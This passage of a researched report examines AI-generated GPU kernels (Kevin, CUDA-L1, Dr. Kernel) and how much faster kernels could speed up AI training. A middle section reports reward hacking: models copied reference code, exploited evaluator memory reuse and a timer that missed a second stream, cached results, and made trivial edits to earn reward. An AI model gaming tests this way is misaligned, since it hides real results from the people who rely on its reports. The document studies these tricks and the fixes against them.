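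An early attempt can be useful even if it fails, so each attempt also earns credit for the scores of later ones. Its reward is its own score, plus 0.4 times the next score, plus 0.4² times the one after that, and so on. Suppose the first and third of the four attempts crash, the second runs correctly at a speedup of 0.6, and the fourth reaches 1.2. The scores are 0, 0.9, 0 and 1.5, and the rewards are 0.46, 1.14, 0.6 and 1.5, so the crash just before the best kernel earns more than the first crash.

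Each training step produced 512 kernels, from 16 separate series of four attempts at each of eight tasks, so the 40 steps of the final run produced about 20,000. Longer training made the model unstable. QwQ-32B always starts its reasoning with "Okay," but after about 40 steps it began to produce openings such as "Okay Holy crap". The share of odd openings started rising about 15 steps before the model's output turned into repetitive nonsense, so the team used it as a warning sign. Limiting the size of each weight update delayed the collapse until step 100.

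### Kevin on tasks it had not seen

Kevin trained on 180 KernelBench tasks. Baronio and colleagues tested it on 20 other KernelBench tasks and 80 new ones. To make a new task, they picked one compute-heavy operation, such as a convolution or matrix product, and two to five lighter ones, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to combine them into a PyTorch program. They discarded any program that ran in less than 0.1 milliseconds, because launching the kernel would take up too much of that time.

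For each task, each model made 16 series of eight attempts, and the results below use the best of those 128 kernels. The baseline is PyTorch's eager mode on an Nvidia H200. The mean over all tasks counts a failed task as a speedup of 0. Dividing this mean by the share of tasks solved gives the mean over solved tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean speedup, all tasks | Mean speedup, solved tasks | Tasks faster than PyTorch | Tasks at 1.5 or more |
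|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10 | 1.34 | 43% | 20% |
| Same model, trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85 | 1.04 | 43% | 16% |
| QwQ-32B before training | 56% | 0.53 | 0.95 | 23% | 10% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78 | 2.05 | 21% | 13% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 27% | 0.30 | 1.11 | 9% | 4% |

Training helped Kevin solve far more tasks than its base model and beat PyTorch on almost twice as many. Kevin leads o4-mini because it solves tasks more reliably. o4-mini's kernels were faster on average on the tasks it solved than Kevin's were on the tasks Kevin solved, but o4-mini may have solved the tasks with the most room for improvement.

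The mean of 1.10 understates what a user would gain, because a user would keep PyTorch on the 18% of tasks that Kevin failed. That raises the mean to at least 1.28. But Kevin beat PyTorch on only 43% of tasks, so the user would gain nothing on most tasks.

Kevin did better by revising its kernels than by starting from scratch each time. Its mean speedup was 1.10 when it made 16 series of eight attempts per task and 0.65 when it made 128 separate attempts. In one series, it merged a 3D convolution with three simple functions. The first kernel had a speedup of 1.06, the second failed to compile, and the third had a worse loop order and a speedup of 0.61. A better loop order raised the fourth to 1.19. On the seventh attempt, Kevin wrote the convolution's size into the code as a constant so that the compiler could unroll the innermost loops, and the speedup rose to 1.93.

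The 80 new tasks are a fair test of how Kevin handles new combinations of familiar operations. They use the same kinds of operation as the training tasks, so they don't show how it would do on unfamiliar ones. Baronio and colleagues also point out that every task has one fixed input size, and the measured speedups are accurate only for that size on an H200.

### Kernels that fool the evaluator

Reward hacking is worse in training than in testing, because training makes a trick that scores well once more likely on every later attempt. Baronio and colleagues tried a smaller model with 7 billion weights, which could rarely write a correct kernel. Cheating was almost the only way it earned any reward, so training reinforced the cheating. It copied the PyTorch program, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. Kevin's larger starting model cheated less,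 but on tasks with several operations it rewrote the ones that needed little computation and left the convolution to PyTorch. To stop the cheating, the team gave a score of 0 to any answer that called PyTorch's own operations.

They also confirmed that the KernelBench evaluator reused memory, as METR had suspected, which let a kernel pass after computing only part of the output. They fixed this by running the new kernel first. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's list of common tricks includes kernels that do nothing and rely on this reuse, and real CUDA code that the program never calls.

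Incorrect kernels can still pass improved checks. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that the startup's own agent wrote in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. The kernel merged a linear layer, a dropout step and a softmax, and ran 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch while reading garbage from memory. It passed Wafer's checks until the company added one for determinism, which tests that the same input always gives the same output. A softmax over many values makes each of them tiny, which may be why the wrong answers fell within the tolerance.

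### CUDA-L1 before and after the timing fix

The largest false claim since Sakana's came from CUDA-L1, a model from a group called DeepReinforce. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, started with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and trained it in three stages:

1. Six existing language models wrote kernels for the 250 KernelBench tasks. DeepSeek-V3 learned to imitate the 2,105 that worked.
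2. The model wrote its own kernels and trained on the correct ones, whatever their speed.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded speed. Each prompt contained several earlier kernels with their measured speedups, chosen to include both fast and slower ones, and the model had to explain the differences before writing a new one.

In the latest version of the paper, the kernels have a mean speedup of 3.12 over PyTorch on an A100, a median of 1.42 and a maximum of 120. Li and colleagues write that 82 of the 250 kernels in their initial version exploited a fault in the timer, which inflated the average speedup to 18. DeepReinforce calls that number "entirely fake" on its *CUDA-L1* project page.

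KernelBench put a start marker and an end marker in the GPU's main stream, or queue of work, and measured the time between them. CUDA-L1's kernels opened a second stream and did their work there. The end marker didn't wait for the second stream, so the timer missed most of the computation. The fix makes the end marker wait for every stream.

Outsiders helped uncover the problems. On Hugging Face's *CUDA-L1* discussion page, a reader praised the work but questioned its methodology, and the team replied that it had fixed the timing and added stronger baselines. GitHub users also found a program that returned an object holding the two input matrices and multiplied them only when the correctness check read the result, after the timer had stopped. Other kernels silently shrank the batch of inputs, or stored an old result and returned it when a new input was at the same memory address.

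The later sections of the revised paper still contain figures that must predate the fix, since they contradict its abstract. Both sets of numbers are mean speedups for kernels that the system had optimised on an A100:

| GPU | Later sections | Abstract | Median, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40 | 16.5 | 3.12 | 1.31 |
| RTX 3090 | 19.0 | 2.50 | 1.18 |
| H100 | 17.8 | 2.39 | 1.32 |
| H20 | 13.9 | 2.37 | 1.34 |

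The old list of best kernels includes a 166-fold speedup for a plain matrix product, which is possible only if PyTorch's library runs at 0.6% of the chip's peak speed or less.

The fault probably also explains one of the paper's scientific findings. Li and colleagues report that optimisations multiply one another's effects, and their main example is a recurrent network (a bidirectional GRU). One optimisation is a CUDA graph, which records a series of kernels so that the processor can launch them all with one command. The table gives the speedups they measured:

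| Changes made to the kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|
| CUDA graph only | 2.0 |
| Extra streams only | 1.0 |
| CUDA graph and extra streams | 262 |
| Everything except the graph | 1.0 |
| Everything except the extra streams | 2.0 |
| All four changes | 446 |

A timer that ignores the second stream would give the same pattern, because it would measure only how long the processor takes to launch the work. With extra streams alone, the program still launches 36 kernels one after another, which takes about as long as before. Adding a graph reduces this to one launch, and the measured time falls almost to zero. After the fix, the largest speedup for any complete network was 24.9, far below 446, but the abstract still lists the "multiplicative nature of optimizations" among the principles that CUDA-L1 uncovered. Some optimisations do depend on one another, but this example is poor evidence of that.

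### What a mean of 3.12 and a median of 1.42 imply

The corrected timing is careful, but the average is still hard to interpret. Each candidate ran for 30 minutes on its own GPU, alternating in random order with the PyTorch version, and any speedup above 3x had to hold up on another GPU of the same type.

Half of the 250 kernels have a speedup of 1.42 or less, and three quarters have 2.25 or less. The mean is 3.12, so the fastest quarter must average at least 7.6. The fastest kernel has a speedup of 120, which alone adds 0.48 to the mean.

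An ordinary mean of speedups is also a poor measure of the time saved. If all 250 tasks originally took the same time, the quartiles imply that the new kernels would run the whole set at most 2.0 times as fast as before, however fast the best quarter is.

Some of the large speedups come from inefficient PyTorch baselines. CUDA-L1's showcased result is a 64-fold speedup on the diagonal-matrix task, where Sakana's revised system had reached 51-fold. CUDA-L1 achieved this with one line of ordinary PyTorch and no CUDA, so the result is weak evidence of the model's skill with GPUs.

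Li and colleagues also measured the kernels against stronger baselines. They asked Claude 4 to rewrite the PyTorch programs with CUDA graphs, which worked for 229 tasks. The other extra baselines are torch.compile and its "reduce-overhead" mode, which cuts the time spent launching work:

| Baseline | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Median, complete networks | Kernels above 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
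| PyTorch, eager | 3.12 | 1.42 | 1.94 | 226 of 250 |
| torch.compile | 2.77 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 203 of 250 |
| torch.compile, reduce-overhead | 2.88 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 200 of 250 |
| CUDA graphs | 2.81 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 147 of 229 |

The median speedup is higher against torch.compile than against eager mode, which is odd, though KernelBench's first scores showed the same pattern. On complete networks, which are closer to real use, the typical gain over the better baselines is about 10%. A user could also pick the fastest baseline for each task, which would shrink the gain further.

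CUDA-L1 was trained to imitate kernels that were answers to the same 250 KernelBench tasks on which it was scored, with no held-out tasks. Its results are therefore best read as the outcome of a long search over KernelBench, with model training as part of that search.

By that measure, the training helped. A search that put DeepSeek-R1's best earlier kernels in its prompt but never changed its weights had a median of 1.17 and a mean of 1.41. Training without earlier kernels in the prompt raised these to 1.33 and 2.41, and the full method raised them to 1.42 and 3.12. The median rose only modestly, and most of the rise in the mean comes from a minority of tasks.

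### Dr. Kernel and trivial edits

A model can also earn a reward without cheating or producing a useful speedup. It can rewrite one step that takes little time and leave the rest to PyTorch. The resulting program is correct, runs at about the original speed, and often measures very slightly faster. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "lazy optimization". In one example, the generated kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no measurable time. A better solution to the same task merged most of the operations, and its new kernels accounted for 86% of the GPU time.

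Researchers from TikTok and universities in Hong Kong and Singapore trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, to write kernels in Triton. The models first imitated 8,000 conversations in which GPT-5 wrote kernels and revised them after seeing the results. They then went through reinforcement learning with three attempts per series.

To discourage trivial edits, Liu and colleagues added a term to the reward for a correct kernel:

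$$R = 1 + \min(\text{speedup}, 3) + \frac{\text{GPU time spent in the generated kernels}}{\text{total GPU time}}$$

The last term can't exceed 1, so writing a slow kernel to increase its share of the time isn't worthwhile. The cap of 3 on the speedup limits the effect of a timing error. The team also discarded training examples in which the generated kernels took less than 30% of the GPU time and kept all those above 40%. Between those thresholds, the chance of keeping an example rose with the kernels' share of the time.

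Liu and colleagues changed GRPO as well. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and that average includes the attempt itself, so a rare success raises its own baseline. If one of 16 attempts scores 1.6 and the rest score 0, the successful attempt's reward is 1.5. If only two attempts are left in the group, as can happen late in a series, its reward is 0.8. Liu and colleagues instead subtract the average of the other attempts, which gives 1.6 in both cases. Training with this rule kept improving after ordinary GRPO had levelled off at about 200 steps.

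Their evaluator records which Triton kernels run and rejects any answer that runs none, which catches programs that define a kernel but never call it. Without this check, training levelled off after about 50 steps. Liu and colleagues also ran AutoTriton, an earlier open model for writing Triton kernels, and found that about 10% of its answers on single operations were hacks of this kind.

They then compared the results with eager mode and torch.compile on an H100. The table covers KernelBench's level 2, the sequences of operations that a kernel can merge, and gives the share of kernels that are correct and reach each speedup:

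| Model | Eager, 1.0 | Eager, 1.2 | Eager, 1.5 | Compiled, 1.0 | Compiled, 1.2 | Compiled, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 13.1% | 22.1% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 26.7% | 9.2% | 20.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Dr. Kernel, 8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 20.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Dr. Kernel, 14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 7.4% | 23.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

A quarter of the 14B model's kernels have a speedup of at least 1.2 over eager mode, but only about one in fifty has that speedup over torch.compile. Most of the gain came from merging operations, which the compiler already does. Liu and colleagues argue that beating torch.compile by any margin is meaningful, because trivial edits usually don't beat it. They are partly right, since the share of kernels that beat the baseline fell by half when the baseline changed from eager mode to torch.compile. But more than 90% of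 the remaining wins are speedups below 1.2, and a kernel that only ties with the compiled code will measure slightly faster about half the time.

With only 14 billion weights, Dr. Kernel is still about as good as the much larger GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this level, in both tests. It falls well behind on complete networks, where 1.2% of its kernels ran at least 1.2 times as fast as eager mode, compared with 12% of GPT-5's. When Liu and colleagues allowed extra rounds of revision and kept the best kernel from each series, the share of level 2 kernels reaching that speedup rose from 25.6% to 47.8%.

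### Which results can be compared

The three projects use the same family of tasks, but their headline figures come from different tests. For Dr. Kernel and GPT-5, the shares below are averages across the three levels of KernelBench, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

| System | Tasks | Baseline and GPU | Correct | Faster than baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin, 32B | 100 held out | Eager, H200 | 82% | 43% | mean 1.10 |
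| o4-mini, in Kevin's test | same 100 | Eager, H200 | 38% | 21% | mean 0.78 |
| CUDA-L1, 671B | 250, also used in training | Eager, A100 | 99.6% | 90% | median 1.42, mean 3.12 |
| CUDA-L1, 671B | 250, also used in training | torch.compile, A100 | 99.6% | 81% | median 1.72, mean 2.77 |
| Dr. Kernel, 14B | 250 | Eager, H100 | | 30% | |
| Dr. Kernel, 14B | 250 | torch.compile, H100 | | 18% | |
| GPT-5, in Dr. Kernel's test | 250 | Eager, H100 | | 31% | |
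| GPT-5, in Dr. Kernel's test | 250 | torch.compile, H100 | | 19% | |

Rows from the same paper with the same baseline can be compared, so Kevin is better than o4-mini, and Dr. Kernel is about level with GPT-5. Comparing rows across papers is misleading. Kevin's score uses the best of 128 kernels per task, while Dr. Kernel's is the success rate of individual kernels after three attempts. CUDA-L1's 90% is for tasks it was trained on, so it doesn't show that CUDA-L1 is three times as good as Dr. Kernel, which scored 30%.

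Dr. Kernel's evaluation also follows KernelBench's official PyTorch setup. Zhang and colleagues later found that TF32 was off in that setup. If it was also off in Dr. Kernel's evaluation, turning it on would eliminate some of the wins against eager mode.

### Matrix products, other input sizes and other chips

A faster matrix product would be the most useful result for training large models, and the hardest to get. Liu and colleagues note that tasks with a single operation often require beating highly tuned library routines. On those tasks, which include many operations besides matrix products, 5% of Dr. Kernel's kernels and 8% of GPT-5's were at least 1.2 times as fast as torch.compile.

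DeepReinforce's next system, CUDA-L2, targets this case. *CUDA L2 Surpassing cuBLAS Performance for Matrix Multiplication* claims that it beats Nvidia's own library. DeepReinforce trains it first on general kernels and then only on products of 16-bit matrices, with a reward based on hardware measurements as well as running time. If a library already runs a large product at 80% of an H100's peak, the speedup can be 1.25 at most. Small or oddly shaped matrices leave more room for improvement, because libraries often run them far below peak.

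Kevin's best convolution kernel is also limited in the input sizes it can handle, as were some of Sakana's later kernels. It hard-codes the convolution's size, which is fine in a network where that size never changes, but a library routine has to handle whatever sizes its users pass in.

Generated kernels carry over fairly well between Nvidia's GPUs. CUDA-L1's kernels, written for the A100, have median speedups of 1.18 to 1.34 times on four other Nvidia models, compared with 1.42 on the A100. Nvidia already supplies tuned libraries for these chips, and the case for generated kernels is stronger where such libraries don't exist yet, because people are slow to write them. Baronio and colleagues mention that an efficient version of FlashAttention for the H100's generation of chips took two years. AlphaEvolve's large gains on encryption kernels for TPUs also support this case, since few people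 had tuned that code.

People still have to check the kernels before using them. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that models can produce good pieces of kernel code but cannot yet write production kernels without human help.

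## What faster kernels do for a whole training run

KernelBench times each kernel on a single GPU. A large training run uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs that exchange data over a network and wait for one another. How much time a faster kernel saves depends on how much of the run is spent in that kernel and how close the GPUs already are to their peak speed.

### Where the time goes

*On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) reports that matrix products account for more than 99% of the arithmetic in training Meta's LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and more than 99% of the computing time in a training step on devices from a phone to an Nvidia A100. Those times seem to be the number of operations divided by each chip's speed, which assumes that every operation runs equally fast. When Ivanov and colleagues timed a real layer, matrix products took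 61% of the time.

The small steps can still take substantial time and memory in current models. *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026) describes software for training models that control robots. Its developers replaced an activation function and a normalisation step with merged kernels, whose output matched PyTorch's bit for bit in the forward and backward passes. The kernels, together with wider use of 32-bit numbers in normalisation, raised training speed from 25.1 to 29.6 samples a second on each GPU, an 18% increase. They also cut peak memory use by a fifth. The team had already tuned communication before merging these steps.

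Communication takes a large and variable share of training time. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports measurements from five production jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20% of each training step in one job, up to 55% in another, and between those shares in the other three. Some of it may have overlapped with computing, so removing it might not have saved that much time.

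*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rougher figure of 10–15% for communication on 64 GPUs. Splitting a model's layers among four groups of chips adds 15–25% idle time, because some groups have nothing to do at the start and end of each batch. Spreading a job over randomly chosen machines in a 512-GPU cluster can slow it two- to threefold, a bigger effect than most kernels have.

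Mixture-of-experts models add overhead to training. They store many sub-networks, called experts, but send each token through only a few, so the model can grow while the arithmetic per token stays small. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) describe how they rebuilt the Allen Institute for AI's training software for these models. In the old version, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token hardly changed. The software gathered weights from other chips for every small batch and then discarded them. It also copied token counts to the main processor, which made the GPU wait.

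The new version keeps the weights in place, sends tokens to them, and leaves the counts on the GPU. These changes remove delays without making any multiplication faster. Overlapping communication with computation worked less well, because it could slow the kernels by more time than it saved.

All these losses lower a run's utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), *EngGPT2* (2026) and *Mecellem Models* (2026) describe language models trained at about a fifth of the hardware's peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports a much higher figure.

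| Run | GPUs | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Tao and colleagues, 1.2 trillion weights | 512 B300s | 38% |
| *EngGPT2*, main phase | up to 512 | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, pretraining | B300s | 21% when running steadily, 18% including restarts |
| *Mecellem Models* | up to 400 H100s | 19% to 21% |

The 38% is 858 trillion useful operations a second divided by the B300's 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion. That run used an 8-bit format for part of its work, and the chip's 8-bit peak is higher, so 38% overstates how busy the hardware was. Utilisation fell in later phases of EngGPT2's training, to about 14% with long texts, 8% in the next phase, and well below 10% in the final fine-tuning. None of these runs comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose utilisation may be higher.

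### The most that better kernels could save

A low utilisation figure makes the room for faster kernels look bigger than it is. In a run at 21% of peak, the useful arithmetic would take 21% of the time if the chips did it at full speed. At 80% of peak, roughly the practical limit on an H100, it would take 26%. Even perfect kernels would still need that 26%, and they wouldn't shorten the time spent on the network or waiting. If w is the share of time lost to those two, and U is the utilisation, the largest possible speedup is

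$$S_{max} = \frac{1}{w + U/0.8}$$

| Utilisation | Nothing lost to network and waiting | 20% lost | 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 38% | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 56% | 1.4 | 1.1 | impossible |

The two right-hand columns are closer to the published measurements of large runs. To reach these speedups, engineers would have to perfect every kernel and eliminate all the time that memory-bound steps add. They would also have to stop recomputing intermediate results, which many runs do because the results don't fit in memory. In a controlled test by Tao and colleagues, recomputation reduced throughput by about a fifth.

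If a run at 21% utilisation already uses matrix kernels that reach 80% of peak, those kernels take only about a quarter of the time. Faster matrix products would then close little of the gap to peak, and most of the remaining gains would come from merging small steps and avoiding waits. Faster kernels would help more if the existing library runs the model's particular matrix shapes badly.

A more realistic case is a 1.1x speedup on everything the chips compute, which is about what CUDA-L1's kernels achieved on complete neural networks over the better baselines. If network communication and waiting take 40% of the time, this saves 5.5% of the run. AlphaEvolve's much larger speedup of one Gemini kernel saved 1% of training time, because that kernel was a small part of the work.

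### What people achieved on attention

Human kernel engineers have done their most public work on the attention layer. Attention multiplies two matrices to get a score for every pair of tokens, applies a softmax to the scores, and multiplies the result by a third matrix. The original FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, does this in tiles. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, puts its speedup over PyTorch's standard attention at 2 to 3 times. FlashAttention-2 divided the work better among the GPU's processors. FlashAttention-3 gained speed by using 8-bit numbers, but only on H100-generation and later GPUs.

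Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has matrix units so fast that the softmax between attention's two matrix products becomes the bottleneck, according to *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026). FlashAttention-4, the version for these chips, therefore assigns different groups of threads to the matrix products and the softmax. Kernels may not transfer well even between Blackwell chips. The consumer and data-centre chips supply data to their matrix units differently, and *MpFA* (2026) reports that kernels for the consumer chip can't make full use of the data-centre one.

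Recent improvements are much smaller than the original FlashAttention's. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that beats FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average across 24 test cases on a B200 GPU. A softmax normally subtracts the largest score in each row to keep the exponentials from overflowing. A kernel that works in tiles finds that score only at the end, so it has to correct its running totals whenever a larger one turns up. The new kernel avoids these corrections by subtracting a fixed number instead. For the backward pass, it saves the reciprocal of each row's total and applies it once in advance, rather than inside the loop over all token pairs.

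| Type of attention | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (every token uses every other) | 13.0% faster | 10.4% faster |
| Causal (each token uses only earlier ones) | 1.5% slower | 8.0% faster |

Most large language models train with causal attention, so the second row matters more for them.

The time such a gain saves depends on how much of the run is spent on attention. From the operation counts in Nvidia's Megatron paper, the pairwise part of attention is s/(6h + s) of a layer's arithmetic, where s is the sequence length and h is the number of values per token. That is one seventh when both are 8,192. In Beam's pretraining it was only about 2%, because tokens could attend only to others in the same document. If the shares of time are similar to these shares of arithmetic, a 7.3% faster kernel saves about 1% of the run in the first case and 0.14% in the second. FlashAttention's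 original speedup would have saved 15% to 20% of a run that spent 30% of its time on standard attention.

### One per cent against a year of progress

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency grows by a factor of g every year, a 1% saving is worth

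$$365 \times \frac{\ln(1/0.99)}{\ln g}\ \text{days}$$

of ordinary progress. For g = 3, that is 3.3 days. The estimates of g that Cunningham and colleagues collected vary widely:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | A 1% saving equals |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models (2025) | 1.5 | 9.0 days |
| Pretraining at the largest scale (2025) | 2.5 | 4.0 days |
| Pretraining (2024) | 3 | 3.3 days |
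| All of training (2025) | 3.5 | 2.9 days |
| All of training (2026) | 10 | 1.6 days |

The newest figure, tenfold a year, is from Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues caution that estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are uncertain, so the recent figures are less reliable than they look.

If an estimate of progress counts compute in operations, it leaves out the savings from faster kernels, so those savings are additional. They are still small by comparison. Suppose a run has 21% utilisation and loses 40% of its time to the network and waiting. Perfecting every kernel would make the run 1.5 times as fast, which equals about four and a half months of progress at threefold a year, or a little over two months at tenfold. Engineers could not repeat that gain on the same chip.

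In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as they can on eight H100s, so kernel changes can be compared with other ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, count 77 records since May 2024, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. The optimiser Muon, a new rule for updating the weights, cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a 1.26x speedup, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Software changes that left the model the same also helped. Importing FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for building attention kernels, gave a 30% speedup, and upgrading PyTorch gave 8%.

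Small gains are still worth paying for. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement on the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A 1% saving on a $100 million run would be worth $1 million. Improvements are harder to test on a large run than on one that takes minutes, but an improvement could cost a hundred times as much and still pay for itself.

### Why laboratories report a speedup of 52

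The speedups AI companies report from internal tests are far larger than any in production. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a test the company runs on every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

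The essay warns in a footnote that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The essay doesn't include that code. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* says Anthropic's test optimised a model on a CPU node, a machine without GPUs. If that is the same test, it involves no network between GPUs and none of the CUDA libraries that Nvidia has tuned for years.

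A production run at 21% utilisation could run at most 4.8 times as fast with the same arithmetic, even if every chip reached its theoretical peak. A 52-fold speedup is possible only if the starting code runs at under 2% of peak or does a lot of unnecessary work.

Cunningham and Shetty give an example of how much a speedup depends on how efficient the code already was. In AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical programs, a model made one program 142 times faster, one of the largest speedups, by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard linear-algebra library. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the waste, an AI system made the same kind of change to some Python loops and gained about 1.2%. Another AI-assisted record came from merging two GPU operations, which gained about 0.9%.

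The test is more useful for comparing models, since they all start from the same code. Claude's average on it rose about 17-fold in eleven months. The comparison with people is weaker because it sets an AI system's final result against one working day of a person's work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, company reports show that models generally beat people who spend 8 to 40 hours on such optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

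OpenAI's test is closer to real training. Prime Intellect reports that the test uses the NanoGPT speedrun on one H100 for less than a day. Prime Intellect ran a larger experiment on the speedrun's optimiser task, with 153 attempts by 18 models, each on eight H200s for up to eight days. That task rewards better rules for updating weights, so it measures research ability more than kernel writing.

### The case that AI is improving its own training

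Google and Anthropic present this work as the start of a feedback loop. Jeff Dean described the circuit that *AlphaEvolve* contributed to Google's chips as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Favaro and Clark argue that most AI progress consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is now good at this kind of work. They think the gains would compound even if AI never learned to choose research directions, because each person could direct far more work.

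There is good evidence that the search itself takes few resources. Davis doubted the practical value of AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithms but found it remarkable how few samples the system needed compared with its predecessor. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small training program for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's quality by about 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them when he tuned the program himself. However, most of the examples Cunningham and Shetty list are changes to training settings, which a faster kernel would not have included.

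Agents can also beat experts at writing kernels. TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training its model during the search, improved on the best human version of TriMul by more than 15%. TriMul is a GPU kernel from AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The engineers who had set the task said the strategy resembled the best human one but was better executed, and that most people had failed to merge the more complex operations. This is the strongest published example of an agent writing a better kernel than people, but far fewer engineers have worked on TriMul than on matrix products or standard attention.

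New hardware and new model designs keep creating more kernel work. Blackwell needed new attention kernels, and mixture-of-experts models needed new ways to multiply the uneven batches sent to their experts. Tao and colleagues used AI tools to help develop their kernels and code, but don't estimate how much time this saved. An agent that can adapt a kernel in days would also let people make full use of a new chip sooner. A speedup on a fixed chip doesn't include this benefit.

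These gains don't accumulate, however. Much of a new attention kernel's value comes from reaching the speed the new chip already offers, and engineers must start again when the next chip arrives. An idea like Muon carries over to every chip and to larger models. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that Amdahl's law applies to organisations. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck.

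### The case for a ceiling

Cunningham and Shetty compare an optimisation problem to an apple tree. People can reach every apple, but agents, which pick faster, can reach only the lower ones. If agents can reach a share λ of the apples, the share still on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where x is the money spent on humans (H) or agents (A), and r is how fast each finds apples per dollar. Suppose that a training program has 100 possible improvements and that agents can find 30 of them. Agents will soon find all 30, and running them again will add nothing. A better model that can reach 50 will find 20 more, after which progress depends on people again. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each new model to bring a jump in efficiency, not a permanently faster rate of improvement.

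They very loosely estimate the jump at between a week and a month of one professional's work as of March 2026. Their model also assumes a fixed tree, though they acknowledge that each human discovery can open up new improvements for agents to find, and a new chip does the same.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. They also note that each time a part of training gets faster, it matters less to the total time, as Amdahl's law implies. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Kernels are easy to check, so agents may improve fastest at a part of training that has little room left for speedups.

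They then ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would speed up without more people or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Three factors have to multiply to more than 1:

- How much efficiency improves for a given rise in research effort. Both roughly triple each year in their estimates, so they set this to 1.
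- How much a one-point rise in the index increases research effort. This is the factor they know least about.
- How much the index rises with efficiency. They estimate 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold (e-fold) gain.

The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. They estimate its recent value from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported being four times as productive with Claude. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, so the estimate is about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is too high, but also that the factor has been rising.

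The conclusion is sensitive to the yearly rate of progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples, the first factor is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9% estimate. But research effort has probably also sped up, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

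The threshold is higher for kernels alone. When running times add up, a 1% improvement in kernels raises overall efficiency by 1% times the kernels' share of the running time. If all kernels together take 60% of a run, the 15% threshold becomes about 26% per point. For a single kernel with a 5% share, like the one AlphaEvolve improved, it is about 300%. Both figures assume that kernel research responds to effort as well as AI research in general does. They also assume that the kernels' share stays constant, but each improvement shrinks it, so the threshold would keep rising until a new chip or model design slowed the kernels down again.
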